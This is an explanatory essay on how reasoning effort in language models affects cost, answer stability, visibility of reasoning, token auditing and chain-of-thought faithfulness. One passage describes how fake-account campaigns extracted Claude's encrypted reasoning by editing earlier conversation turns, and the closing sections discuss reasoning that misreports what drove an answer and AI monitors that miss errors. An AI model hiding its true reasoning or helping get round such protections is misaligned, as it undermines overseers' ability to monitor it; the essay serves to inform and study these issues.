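Laddering depends on knowing whether the first answer was right. For software, a developer may have tests. For the mathematics and science questions, Sun and colleagues used the answer key, which nobody asking a real question would have. Such a check improves results even when the answers are random guesses. On a question with four options, a single guess is right 25% of the time, but a check that allows a second, independent guess after a wrong one raises this to about 44%.

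A check that misses errors would accept some wrong low-effort results. If a quarter of the first attempts are wrong and the check misses a fifth of those, 5% of all tasks end with an unnoticed error that high effort might have avoided.

A check can also reject good work, and laddering then wastes money on a retry that can't succeed. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes one such case, in which Claude Opus 5 built a computer-aided design program at all five effort levels. Every version scored 29 out of 31 and failed the same two operations. The identical failures made the researchers suspicious, and they traced both to faults in their own test. After they repaired it, every version scored 31 out of 31, although the highest effort level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. Before the repair, laddering would have triggered an expensive second run, which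 the test would also have rejected.

### Choosing the level in advance

If a model could judge how hard a task was before starting, it could choose an effort level without needing a check or a second run. Sun and colleagues tested this by showing each model the task description and asking it to pick the lowest level at which it would still succeed. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, for example, Kimi K3 solved 79.5% of tasks whether it chose the level itself or the level was random, and its own choices cost only 3.1% less.

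This is also a warning about adaptive thinking, but a limited one, because Sun and colleagues asked for a decision before the work began. Adaptive thinking can respond to what the model finds as it works, such as files that the description of a programming task doesn't mention but that may affect its difficulty.

As an upper bound, the researchers calculated the results of choosing, with hindsight, the cheapest successful run for each task at any effort level. No method in the study came close to this bound, but it includes successes that were due to luck. If a task has a 50% chance of success at each of five levels, at least one of the five runs will succeed 97% of the time, while no rule for choosing a level in advance could do better than 50%. Part of the gap between the bound and the practical methods would therefore remain even if a model judged difficulty perfectly.

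### A good whose worth the buyer cannot judge

From these results, Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning effort is what economists call a **credence good**, something whose value the buyer can't judge even after using it. For example, if a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs, the owner still doesn't know whether the car needed the part. Similarly, a developer who buys xhigh effort and gets working code doesn't know whether low effort would have produced working code for a quarter of the price.

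The developer could try to find out by running the task again at low effort, but this would add to the cost they hoped to reduce. One rerun would also not settle the question, because a failure could result from either the lower effort or bad luck.

The argument is strongest for people with a single, unusual task. A company that sends thousands of similar requests can run a few hundred at two effort levels and compare the averages, as OpenAI and Anthropic both advise. It would then know which level is better value overall, but not which requests needed the extra reasoning.

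Economists worry about credence goods because a seller who knows more than the buyer, such as a car mechanic, can profit by selling too much. A vendor that charges by the token earns more when a model reasons for longer, and it also chooses the default level. But the developer can change that level, whereas a car owner has to rely on the mechanic's diagnosis. Flat-rate subscriptions create the opposite incentive, because the vendor pays for extra reasoning. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, subscribers complained that they were getting too little reasoning.

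Sun and colleagues want vendors to make reasoning charges verifiable and to say what each effort level controls. Verifiable charges would protect customers from paying for tokens the model never generated. That is a separate problem, which depends on how much of the reasoning users can see. Customers still wouldn't know whether the tokens were needed. To find out, they would need results at more than one level, which are expensive to collect. With $14,000 and eight models, the researchers could afford only one run of each agent task at each level in their own study.

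## Stability: whether the same question gets the same answer

A model's average score can stay the same while its answers to individual questions change. Researchers test answer stability in three ways.

| Test | What changes between runs | Possible reasons for a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | Randomness in how the model picks its tokens |
| Rewording | The words, but not the meaning | The wording, or randomness |
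| Change of setting | The effort level | The amount of reasoning, or randomness |

Randomness appears in every row, so the other two tests are hard to interpret without some repetition.

None of the tests shows whether an answer is right. Take the question "Is 91 a prime number?" The correct answer is no, because 91 = 7 × 13. A model that answers yes every time, in every wording and at every effort level, is perfectly stable and always wrong. A second model that answers no in 80% of its runs is right far more often but less stable. If p is the chance of a right answer to a yes-or-no question and the runs are independent, then:

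chance that two runs agree = p² + (1 − p)²

For the second model this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. A model that is right only 20% of the time has the same agreement rate. If more reasoning raised the second model's accuracy from 80% to 95%, agreement would rise to 90.5%. Higher effort can therefore make answers more stable by making more of them correct.

### Paired questions about a line of people

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) tested the effect of rewording with questions about people standing in a line. Each question states who is in front of whom and then asks about the two people at the ends. A program writes every question in two forms. For the second, it turns some of the statements around and shuffles them again, as in this pair with four people.

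| Form | Statements | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Bob is in front of Cal. Amy is in front of Bob. Cal is in front of Dan. | Is Amy in front of Dan? |
| Reworded | Cal is in front of Dan. Bob is behind Amy. Cal is behind Bob. | Is Amy in front of Dan? |

The answer to both is yes. In the full test, half the answers are yes and half are no. The main test has nine sizes, doubling from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs at each size.

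A model can get both forms of a question right, both wrong, or only one right. **Invariance** is the share of pairs in which it gives the same answer to both forms. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so they count as agreement:

invariance = both right + both wrong

average accuracy = both right + ½ × only one right

At minimal effort, GPT-5-mini changed its answer in about a third of the 1,800 pairs of original and reworded questions, yet it scored 70.0% on the original questions and 72.0% on the reworded ones. It got only the original right in 278 pairs and only the reworded form right in 314, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the averages.

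### GPT-5.4 at four effort levels

Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs at four effort levels. These are the combined results for lines of 4 to 1,024 people.

| Effort | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Invariance | Average reasoning tokens, original / reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 0 / 0 |
| low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 1,014 / 1,545 |
| medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 1,641 / 2,718 |
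| high | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2,052 / 3,455 |

Raising reasoning effort from none to low increased accuracy on the original form by 20.6 percentage points and invariance by 16.8 (95% confidence interval 14.7 to 18.8). Medium and high effort added little on average but helped with long lines. In lines of 1,024 people, invariance fell to 78.0% at low effort, while results at medium and high effort stayed nearly perfect.

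At some effort levels, the researchers also repeated the original question unchanged. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to an identical prompt 90.3% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a reworded one, so nearly half of the disagreement would probably have appeared without any rewording. At medium effort, the figures were 98.8% and 98.4%, so rewording made almost no difference.

This is good evidence that reasoning made the model's answers more repeatable as well as less sensitive to wording. But the improvement is tied to the rise in accuracy. At medium effort, the model got 99.4% of the original questions and 98.8% of the reworded ones right, so both answers must have been right in at least 98.2% of pairs. The measured invariance was close to the minimum these accuracies allow.

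The questions also allow a shortcut. The people at the front and back of the line each appear in only one statement, so a model can find one of those statements and answer without working through the line. The test therefore measures how reliably a model handles a long list of facts. Jiang and Zhai do not claim that it measures how many steps of inference the model can perform.

### Stable and wrong at 2,048 people

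A separate set of 200 pairs had 2,048 people in each line. The last three columns of this table follow from the published accuracy and invariance figures.

| Effort | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Invariance | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 47.5% | 39.5% | 13.0% |
| low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
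| medium | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% | 57.5% | 31.5% | 11.0% |
| high | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% | 63.0% | 33.0% | 4.0% |

Low effort had by far the highest invariance and the lowest accuracy on both forms. Almost a third of its pairs had two wrong answers. A model that answers no to everything would have 100% invariance and 50% accuracy, so Jiang and Zhai also correct invariance for chance agreement, using a formula of the same form as Cohen's kappa (κ). They take chance agreement to be q² + (1 − q)², where q is the share of yes answers. At low effort κ was 0.05. Working backwards, this means that the model gave one of the two answers about 90% of the time. It also used 910 reasoning tokens on the reworded questions, compared with 3,623 on the original ones. It may have stopped reasoning early and given a default answer.

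The researchers deliberately produced a similar effect in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by disabling four of its attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Invariance rose from 81.0% to 93.0%, while accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original form and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the reworded one.

High effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original questions to 94.0%, but its accuracy on the reworded ones was only 65.0%, and invariance was 67.0%. Someone who tested only the original wording would think the model had nearly mastered the task. An output cap can't explain the difference, because the model completed its answers, using about 15,000 reasoning tokens on the original questions and 16,600 on the reworded ones.

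The drop from the earlier results could come from the longer line, the mixed phrasing or both. In the shorter questions, the reworded statements all came from one end of the line. At 2,048 people, the program reworded each statement with a 50% chance, so the two kinds of phrasing were mixed throughout. The comparison between effort levels is still fair because all four received the same prompts.

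The reworded prompts may contain errors. One eight-person sample in the paper includes the statement "Mark is behind Donna", but the intended order requires Donna to be behind Mark, so the statements as printed don't determine the answer. GPT-4.1 got 98.5% of the reworded eight-person questions right, so this error can't be common at that size. It could still be common in the 2,048-person questions, where the program used a different rule to choose which statements to reword.

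Unfinished answers can also distort measures of invariance. With a reasoning budget of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B gave matching answers in 99.9% of the pairs it finished. That figure fell to 75.4% when the researchers counted unfinished pairs as disagreements.

### Repeated product recommendations

Higher effort did not make answers more repeatable in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026). The study had models from two providers look up material for each request and recommend products, then compared the lists from repeated runs.

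The paper measured the overlap between two product lists as the number of products on both divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of three products with two in common contain four different products, so their overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. From low to high effort, the average overlap rose from 0.50 to 0.54 for the model the paper calls mini and fell from 0.61 to 0.59 for the one it calls sonnet. The paper attributes only about 0.005 of mini's increase to effort. Higher effort also did not make the lists more similar when the researchers reworded the request.

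The contrast with GPT-5.4 is unsurprising because a question about a line of people has one right answer, which a model that reasons well will reach every time. Many products may suit a shopper equally well, so better reasoning doesn't have to lead to the same list. The model may also find different material on each run, which no effort setting controls.

### A misleading passage in an economics exam

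Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem appeared with and without an irrelevant passage that looked relevant, and with and without a request for an explanation. The models answered each of the four combinations five times, with temperature set to zero to reduce randomness.

The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average. To measure repeatability, Akimitsu counted how often the final answer changed over the five runs:

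consistency = (5 − number of changes) / 5

A model that gives the same answer all five times scores 1. The averages were between 0.86 and 0.88, or about two changes for every three sets of five runs. The models therefore weren't fully repeatable, even at a temperature of zero.

The passage affected consistency differently depending on the type of model.

| Type of model | Number of models | Accuracy, without → with the passage | Change in consistency |
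|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% → 55.1% | −0.015 |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% → 42.1% | +0.009 |
| Has no reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% → 30.4% | +0.017 |

All three types of model lost a similar amount of accuracy. Models that reason by default became slightly less consistent, and models with no reasoning mode became slightly more consistent. Akimitsu concludes that, when misled, a model without reasoning tends to repeat one wrong answer, while a reasoning model changes its answer from one attempt to the next.

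If so, the inconsistency has some practical value. Someone who asks a reasoning model the same question twice and gets conflicting answers knows that at least one is wrong. When the model repeats the same wrong answer, the user gets no such warning, and voting over several runs can't correct it.

The effect is statistically significant (p = 0.003) but small. A fall of 0.015 is one extra change of answer in about 13 sets of five runs. The score combines right and wrong answers, so the repeated wrong answers are inferred from two averages moving in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a model can be stable without being especially accurate. The passage changed its accuracy by only 0.2 points, less than any other model's, but its accuracy was average.

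Akimitsu left every model's reasoning at its default, so the experiment compares types of model rather than effort levels. The 17 models that reason by default also differ from the other 21 in their training and general ability, and only five models had no reasoning mode. The results therefore can't show whether raising a given model's effort level would make its answers more or less consistent.

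### Choices that follow the letter

A question with no correct answer can still test stability. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave models 18 dilemmas between two values, such as candour and care, to answer with A or B. They asked each question 40 times and swapped the labels in half of the runs, so that a model would have to change its letter to keep choosing the same value.

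Some models kept choosing the same letter when the option labels were swapped. On a dilemma about fairness, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs with the options in one order and in all 20 with the labels swapped. Repeating the question in only one order would suggest a perfectly stable preference, while averaging over both orders gives an even split, which looks like neutrality. Won and colleagues call this **position lock** and count a dilemma as locked if the model's more frequent letter is the same in both orders.

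Their test of effort used Claude Opus 5 at all five levels, with 720 runs at each. They measured how firmly the model kept to one option in each dilemma:

concentration = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the share of runs in which the model chose a particular option, regardless of the letter assigned to it. The result is 1 if the model always chooses the same option and 0 if it splits its choices evenly.

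| Effort | Runs with reasoning | Concentration | Locked dilemmas out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0 | 0.947 | 1 |
| medium | 0 | 0.961 | 0 |
| high | 24 | 0.956 | 1 |
| xhigh | 81 | 0.925 | 0 |
| max | 157 | 0.936 | 0 |

Raising the effort increased the share of runs with reasoning from 0% to 21.8%, but barely changed either measure of the model's choices. Position lock was already almost absent at low effort, so more reasoning could hardly reduce it. Concentration was also near its maximum, at 0.94, which means the model chose its preferred option in about 97% of runs.

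The experiment therefore can't show whether higher effort would help a model that does have position lock. The figures also don't show whether Opus 5 preferred the same option at every effort level, because a model could consistently choose one option at low effort and the other at max. Comparing its choices on each dilemma across effort levels would show whether its preferences changed.

According to Anthropic's July 2026 descriptions, Claude always reasons at xhigh and max. In this test, from the same month, Opus 5 reasoned in 11% of runs at xhigh and 22% at max, as the second column shows. In another batch at max effort, with the dilemmas in Korean and thinking explicitly turned on, it reasoned in 68% of runs. A researcher who compares effort levels on short questions may mostly be comparing answers produced without reasoning.

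Three other models had more position lock to begin with. The next table shows how many of the 18 dilemmas were locked under each of three conditions. In the first condition, the Claude models ran in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Flash ran in another agent program.

| Model | In an agent program | Through the API, reasoning off | Through the API, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
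| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 18 | Not available | 4 |

The numbers fall from left to right. Reasoning can't explain the first drop for the Claude models, because it was off in both conditions, and the second drop is only two or three dilemmas. A model that chose at random would also appear locked on about six of the 18 dilemmas, because its more frequent letter would sometimes match by chance. All the Claude results through the API are close to or below six.

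Opus 4.8 also reasoned in only 17.6% of the runs where reasoning was turned on. DeepSeek's drop from 18 to 4 is far too large to be chance, but the program changed along with the reasoning. These results make it plausible that reasoning reduces position lock, but they don't show how much of the reduction it causes.

### Comparing one effort level with another

In an early comparison of effort levels, *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) looked mainly at the reasoning text. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini 100 programming tasks at low, medium and high effort, with identical prompts. They measured how many short strings of characters and words the texts shared, reviewed the reasoning by hand, and compared how many programs passed their tests. They concluded that the logical structure of the reasoning stayed consistent across the three levels.

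This is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem. OpenAI doesn't return o3-mini's raw reasoning. Xue and colleagues prompted their models to set out numbered steps, and o3-mini wrote an average of about six per task. They were therefore probably comparing explanations written for the reader, which could look alike even if the hidden reasoning differed. Texts about the same programming task also share many words, even when their logic differs. And two similar explanations can lead to different programs, only one of which works.

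Comparing answers avoids these problems but requires repeated runs at each effort level. If two low-effort runs agree on 85% of questions, and a low-effort run agrees with a high-effort run on 80%, the change in effort accounts for only about five of the 20 points of disagreement. Without the comparison between low-effort runs, all 20 points might appear to come from effort. The reversals in the agent tests raised the same difficulty.

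*Can Cities Have Personalities?* (2026) gives a partial comparison between repeated runs at one setting and runs at different settings. GPT-6 gave cities a set of personality scores. In 18 runs for Tokyo at one setting, 85.4% of the scores matched exactly. For New York and Paris, the researchers ran the model once each at Instant, Medium and High, and 79.4% and 73.5% of the scores matched, respectively.

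The figures may be lower because the setting changed some ratings, or because New York and Paris are harder to rate consistently than Tokyo. The paper warns that one run per setting can't isolate the effect of reasoning effort. Nearly all the scores were within one point of each other in all three cases, so any effect on these ratings was small.

Even average results can shift between identical experiments. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested whether telling a model to act as a particular kind of scientist improved its answers, and ran the same questions three times. The instruction appeared to add 1.8 percentage points in the first run, nothing in the second and 0.4 in the third. A 1.8-point difference between two effort levels, each run once, could also be due to chance.

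The researchers also tried to compare minimal with low reasoning, but the provider still returned reasoning tokens at the minimal setting, so those runs couldn't show how the model performed without reasoning. If the researchers had recorded only the setting they requested, they could have concluded that the model's answers were stable across levels when it had done similar amounts of reasoning at both.

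## What users see of the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer show users a model's raw reasoning. Depending on the vendor, the model and a display setting, users get a summary, an empty field or nothing. The display setting is separate from the effort level, so paying for more reasoning does not let users see more of it.

### From raw text to summaries

Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Qwen3 or gpt-oss on their own machine can read, save or edit its reasoning, which is ordinary output. Muennighoff and colleagues edited a model's reasoning this way when they added "Wait". A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still hide the reasoning.

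In early 2025, two commercial models showed users all or nearly all of their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (March 2026), apart from passages that Anthropic withheld for safety. Anthropic advertised the "transparency" this gave, then switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models. Google showed Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning in AI Studio, its website for developers to try out prompts, and later replaced it with summaries too.

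OpenAI has kept raw reasoning from its users since o1. These were the arrangements in the three companies' APIs in October and November 2026.

| Model | Raw reasoning | Summary | Default display when the model reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No | On request | No reasoning text |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | On request | No reasoning text |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier Claude 4 models | No | Yes | Summary |
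| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and the Claude 5 models | No | On request | Empty field |

Anthropic uses a second model to summarize the reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning is not given the summary. These summaries keep the "key ideas", so they may leave out a detail that turns out to matter. OpenAI offers concise and detailed summaries, depending on the model, and may require a company to verify its identity before using them.

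Users cannot reliably see the reasoning by asking for it in the prompt. Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and several other Claude models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the reply.

### The encrypted copy

Developers receive Claude's full reasoning in a form they can't read. Programs that use tools need to send this reasoning back to Claude. When Claude calls a tool, it stops until the program sends the result in a new request, and it can continue from that point only if the request also includes its earlier reasoning.

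Anthropic returns the reasoning in a **thinking block**, which has a text field for the summary and a signature field with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer's program sends the block back unchanged, and Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning back into the prompt. This works even if the text field is empty, and the server ignores anything a developer writes into an empty field.

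OpenAI includes an encrypted copy of the reasoning when a developer asks it not to store responses. Otherwise, the developer can refer to the stored response by its identifier. Google attaches a signature to every reasoning step, even a brief one.

Developers cannot always reuse these copies after switching models. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read Fable 5.1's reasoning, so a conversation that moves from Fable to Opus loses it. On Anthropic's API, a conversation that moves up from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 keeps its reasoning. OpenAI also removes reasoning when a conversation moves to another model family or to a less capable model.

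Editing the conversation can have the same effect. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI drops a piece of reasoning if the developer has edited anything before it. On Claude Fable 5.2, a request with such an edit returns an error unless the developer has agreed to let Anthropic drop the affected reasoning.

The hidden text also costs money more than once, because newer Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the conversation, where it counts as input. At the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing* (November 2026), 30,000 reasoning tokens on Opus 5.5 cost 60 cents when the model generates them. Each later request that includes them adds 12 cents, or 0.6 cents if they come from the cache.

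### Effort and display are separate settings

Opus 5.5 has separate settings for reasoning effort and for displaying the reasoning. A developer who chooses max effort but leaves the display setting at its default gets an empty text field, however long the model reasons. Turning summaries on lets the developer read a summary of any reasoning, even at low effort. OpenAI's example about the capital of France combines low effort with a request for the most detailed summary available. Google also has separate parameters for the thinking level and summaries.

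The effort setting can determine whether there is any reasoning to summarise. At low effort, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, so the response contains no thinking block even if the developer asked for a summary. Gemini still returns its signature in such cases, but the summary may be empty because the model did too little reasoning.

In early September 2026, Anthropic still described Claude as always thinking at xhigh and max effort. By the end of October, Anthropic had dropped that description from *Steering thinking* and warned that no effort level guarantees a thinking block on every request. That matches the test by Won and colleagues, in which Opus 5 mostly answered without reasoning even at max effort. Anthropic also says that Claude may skip reasoning at any level when a request only delivers a tool result, and that it tends to reason less per request as a conversation grows.

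If a response has no thinking block, Claude normally answered without reasoning, but if it has a block with an empty field, Claude probably reasoned and the display setting hid the text. The distinction is less clear on Amazon's cloud service. Amazon warns in its *Adaptive thinking* guide that some models accept a request for a summary and return no text, or no block at all. Where the service reports the number of reasoning tokens in the usage record, that number is a better guide than the presence of text.

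### What 312 hidden tokens cost

Users may see only a small part of a model's output. In a usage record in Anthropic's documentation, 312 of the 348 output tokens, or about 90%, are reasoning. That leaves 36 tokens, about 27 words, for the answer. At Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, the full output would cost about $0.0070, of which $0.0062 would be for reasoning.

| | Summary on | Summary omitted |
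|---|---|---|
| Reasoning the user can read | A summary | None |
| Answer the user can read | About 36 tokens | About 36 tokens |
| Charge for 312 reasoning tokens | $0.00624 | $0.00624 |
| Charge for the other 36 tokens | $0.00072 | $0.00072 |
| Charge for writing the summary | None | None |
| Total for output | $0.00696 | $0.00696 |

A request like this costs less than a cent, including a hundredth of a cent for its 25 input tokens. The output for a million such requests would cost $6,960, including $6,240 for reasoning that nobody outside Anthropic can read in full.

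Anthropic bills for the original reasoning and not for the summary, so counting the words in the summary wouldn't reveal the charge. If a higher effort level tripled the reasoning to 936 tokens and left the answer at 36, the output would cost about 1.9 cents, and the hidden share would rise from 90% to 96%. With the display setting on "omitted", the user would still see only the 36 answer tokens.

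### Text between tool calls

An agent often writes short remarks as it works, such as what it found in a file or what it will do next. On Claude Fable 5, these remarks can also reach the user as summaries. The blogger Matrix complained about this in *Fable 5 as an agent* after replies from their own agents went missing. In a test, a Fable 5 session wrote four short stories, each followed by a trivial tool call. Two stories arrived word for word, and the other two came back in thinking blocks instead of as ordinary text.

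Amazon's documentation (November 2026) confirms the mechanism, for which four trials by one critic would be thin evidence on their own. On Fable 5, the server summarises text that the model writes between tool calls and returns the summary as a thinking block, but only once the conversation contains at least one tool result. Short passages may come through unchanged, and the final answer always does. Customers cannot turn the feature on or off.

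Matrix's objection concerns people who talk to an agent while it works. If a user asks halfway through a task why the agent chose a particular software library, the agent may reply between two tool calls, so the user may see a summary instead of the full reply. That summary could leave out details the user needed to correct the agent in time.

Matrix also claimed that Anthropic's documentation didn't mention the practice, which is no longer true. By November 2026, Anthropic described "progress updates" between tool calls on Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and four other models. Anthropic presents these updates as notes written for the person watching, but returns them in the same kind of block as reasoning, and the display setting determines what arrives.

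| Display setting | Reasoning | Progress updates |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted (default on these models) | Empty | Empty |
| Updates (a test feature) | Empty | Summary |
| Summarised | Summary | Summary, in a block that looks the same as reasoning |

A developer who keeps the default settings therefore gets no text from either. The application can show no output for long stretches even though the model has been writing notes for the user.

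Higher effort can make this worse, because these models write fewer progress updates at higher effort and during long series of tool calls. Sonnet 5.5's setting with the least thinking turns off the reasoning before the first action and always returns any updates as readable text, so it can show the user more than the default does. This setting works only at high effort or below.

### In the chat apps

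Chat app users have less control over how much of the reasoning they see, because the vendor or the app's developer has already chosen what to display. When o1 came out in 2024, ChatGPT showed a model-written summary of its reasoning. At the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9to5Google reported that users could select "Show thinking" in the Gemini app to follow the model's reasoning.

The effort controls in these apps do not change what users see of the reasoning. Users can request more reasoning by moving ChatGPT's slider to Extra High or setting Claude's menu to Max, but neither company describes its control as a way to see more of it.

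Claude's apps and Claude Code store the encrypted blocks and send them back automatically. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. If someone switches accounts during a Claude Code session, Claude loses its earlier reasoning, so the next response is slower and uses more tokens.

### Why the vendors hide it

Vendors now stress copying more than any other reason for limiting what users see. In **distillation**, a developer trains one model on text generated by a stronger one. Reasoning is especially useful for this because it includes the steps as well as the result. Muennighoff and colleagues have already done this, training their own reasoning model with only 1,000 questions and reasoning from Gemini.

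Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* (December 2026) describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to extract Claude's reasoning. Encryption alone did not stop them, because a user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block, send it back, and get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Anthropic now checks for such edits, starting with new accounts, where it found the most abuse. Anthropic doesn't name any company or say how many incidents there were, so outsiders can't judge the size of the problem.

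Anthropic also presents distillation as a safety problem, because the copy may gain the original model's abilities without its protections against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. This argument also serves the company's commercial interests. In its 2024 post on o1, OpenAI openly listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw reasoning from users, along with user experience and its wish to monitor that reasoning.

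Speed is a weaker reason for withholding the raw reasoning. If a developer omits the summary, the server doesn't have to send it and the answer starts to appear sooner, which is useful in an application that would never display the summary. That justifies letting developers turn the summary off, but it doesn't justify the lack of a setting that returns the raw text. Anthropic says that summarising adds very little delay, and a developer who wanted the raw text could decide whether it was worth the wait.

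Privacy is another reason to encrypt reasoning. Reasoning may contain private information, and encryption keeps that information from other people who read a shared transcript. Privacy does not justify hiding the reasoning from the person who paid for it.

### The case for showing it

Developers objected most loudly when Google stopped showing Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, the visible reasoning had been one of the model's main advantages over OpenAI's o1 and o3. Users on Google's forum called its removal a "massive regression" and complained that they could no longer diagnose faults.

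Suppose an application that reads invoices takes 03/04 to mean 3 April when the customer meant 4 March. The raw reasoning might contain the line where the model chose the wrong reading, and the developer could then add the date format to the prompt. A summary that mentions only "working out the due date" would not show the developer what went wrong.

Google largely accepted the criticism. In *Massive Regression*, the forum thread about the change, someone replying on Google's behalf conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug and to check Gemini's assumptions. TechIssuesToday quotes Logan Kilpatrick, who led the product, as writing that the value of raw thoughts "is clear". The change did benefit developers using the API, who were getting summaries for the first time. Google had already removed the raw text from the API and kept it only in AI Studio.

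Another reply in *Massive Regression* predicted that raw thoughts could become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models did more of their work while reasoning. In October 2026, Google still offered only summaries, according to its guide.

Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to audit a vendor. In the dispute over Claude Code in early 2026, critics had to estimate the length of the hidden text from the signature field, which Anthropic tells developers not to interpret. They could have measured the length if they had the raw text, though reading it would not necessarily have revealed what determined an answer.

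### Checking a hidden token count

The vendor supplies the figure of 312 in the usage record, and a customer who can't see the reasoning can't verify the count. Two proposals from 2025 would let an outside auditor check such figures.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, by Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, presents a way to detect providers that overcount tokens. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways. "Unhappy" could be one token, or two if it is split after "un". A dishonest provider could therefore return the correct text and charge for a longer split. To detect this, a trusted auditor sends the provider a series of requests and applies a statistical test to the reported tokens. The test accumulates evidence of overcounting across responses and limits the chance of accusing an honest provider.

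This kind of audit can show that a provider overcounts tokens as a general practice, but not that a particular bill is wrong. The auditor also needs the text being counted. In Anthropic's example, an auditor who saw only what the customer sees could check the 36 visible tokens but not the 312 hidden ones.

Guoheng Sun and colleagues designed *CoIn* to audit hidden reasoning tokens. The provider turns each token into a numerical fingerprint, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until a single value remains. Changing any token would change that value, so the provider can't alter the list without detection after committing to it. An auditor can check one token's place in the list using a few intermediate values, about nine for a list of 312 tokens, without seeing the other tokens.

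The list could still contain filler, so *CoIn* adds a second check. A small neural network judges from the fingerprints whether randomly chosen parts of the reasoning are relevant to each other and to the answer. Suppose that a provider generated 8,000 tokens and padded the list with 2,000 irrelevant ones. If the auditor draws n tokens at random and recognises filler whenever it appears, then:

chance of missing the padding = 0.8ⁿ

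With 20 draws this is about 1%. In practice the network will make mistakes, and padding that stays on topic would be much harder to detect.

A successful audit would therefore be good evidence that the list has the stated length and looks like reasoning about the question. It could not prove that the model needed those tokens, or even that it generated all of them while working on that request. The method also depends on the vendor's cooperation, because only the vendor can compute the fingerprints. The usage records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give a token count without proof.

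Neither proposal is evidence that any of these companies overcharges. Claude's token counts could, in principle, also be checked more directly, because the developer already holds an encrypted copy of the reasoning. An auditor with the key could decrypt a sample of saved blocks and count the tokens, but Anthropic would have to trust the auditor with text it encrypts to prevent copying.

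## Whether more reasoning makes the explanation more faithful

Even a user who could read all of a model's raw reasoning wouldn't know whether it showed what determined the answer. If higher effort made the reasoning more faithful, that would be a benefit beyond any gain in accuracy. In the most direct test, on open-weight models in 2026, faithfulness clearly improved in some models and changed little in others.

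### Faithfulness and monitorability

**Faithfulness** is how accurately a model's stated reasoning reports what determined its answer. **Monitorability** is how well an observer can predict the model's behaviour from its reasoning text. Unfaithful reasoning can still be very useful for predicting behaviour.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives an invented example in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model can't solve a hard problem, but its prompt contains the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In its reasoning, the model claims to have dreamt that it should multiply 8 by 2, which gives 16. Later it adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is a false account of where the calculation came from, but a reader can still see that the answer came from a sum unrelated to the problem, and could predict that a different sum would produce a different answer.

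Monitorability also depends on the observer, who can have all the relevant text and still misjudge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three AI judges to assess open-weight models' analyses of security flaws in code. The judges had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, but labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. On one model's analyses, they chose the right label 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Two people agreed moderately with each other about the same analyses (κ = 0.56), but the judges barely agreed with either of them (κ of about 0.15).

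*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides monitorability into whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning contains everything the model needed to reach its answer. The longer text produced at higher effort may leave out less but be harder to follow.

### The hint experiment of 2025

The best-known test of faithfulness comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the models' reasoning acknowledged the hints.

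1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
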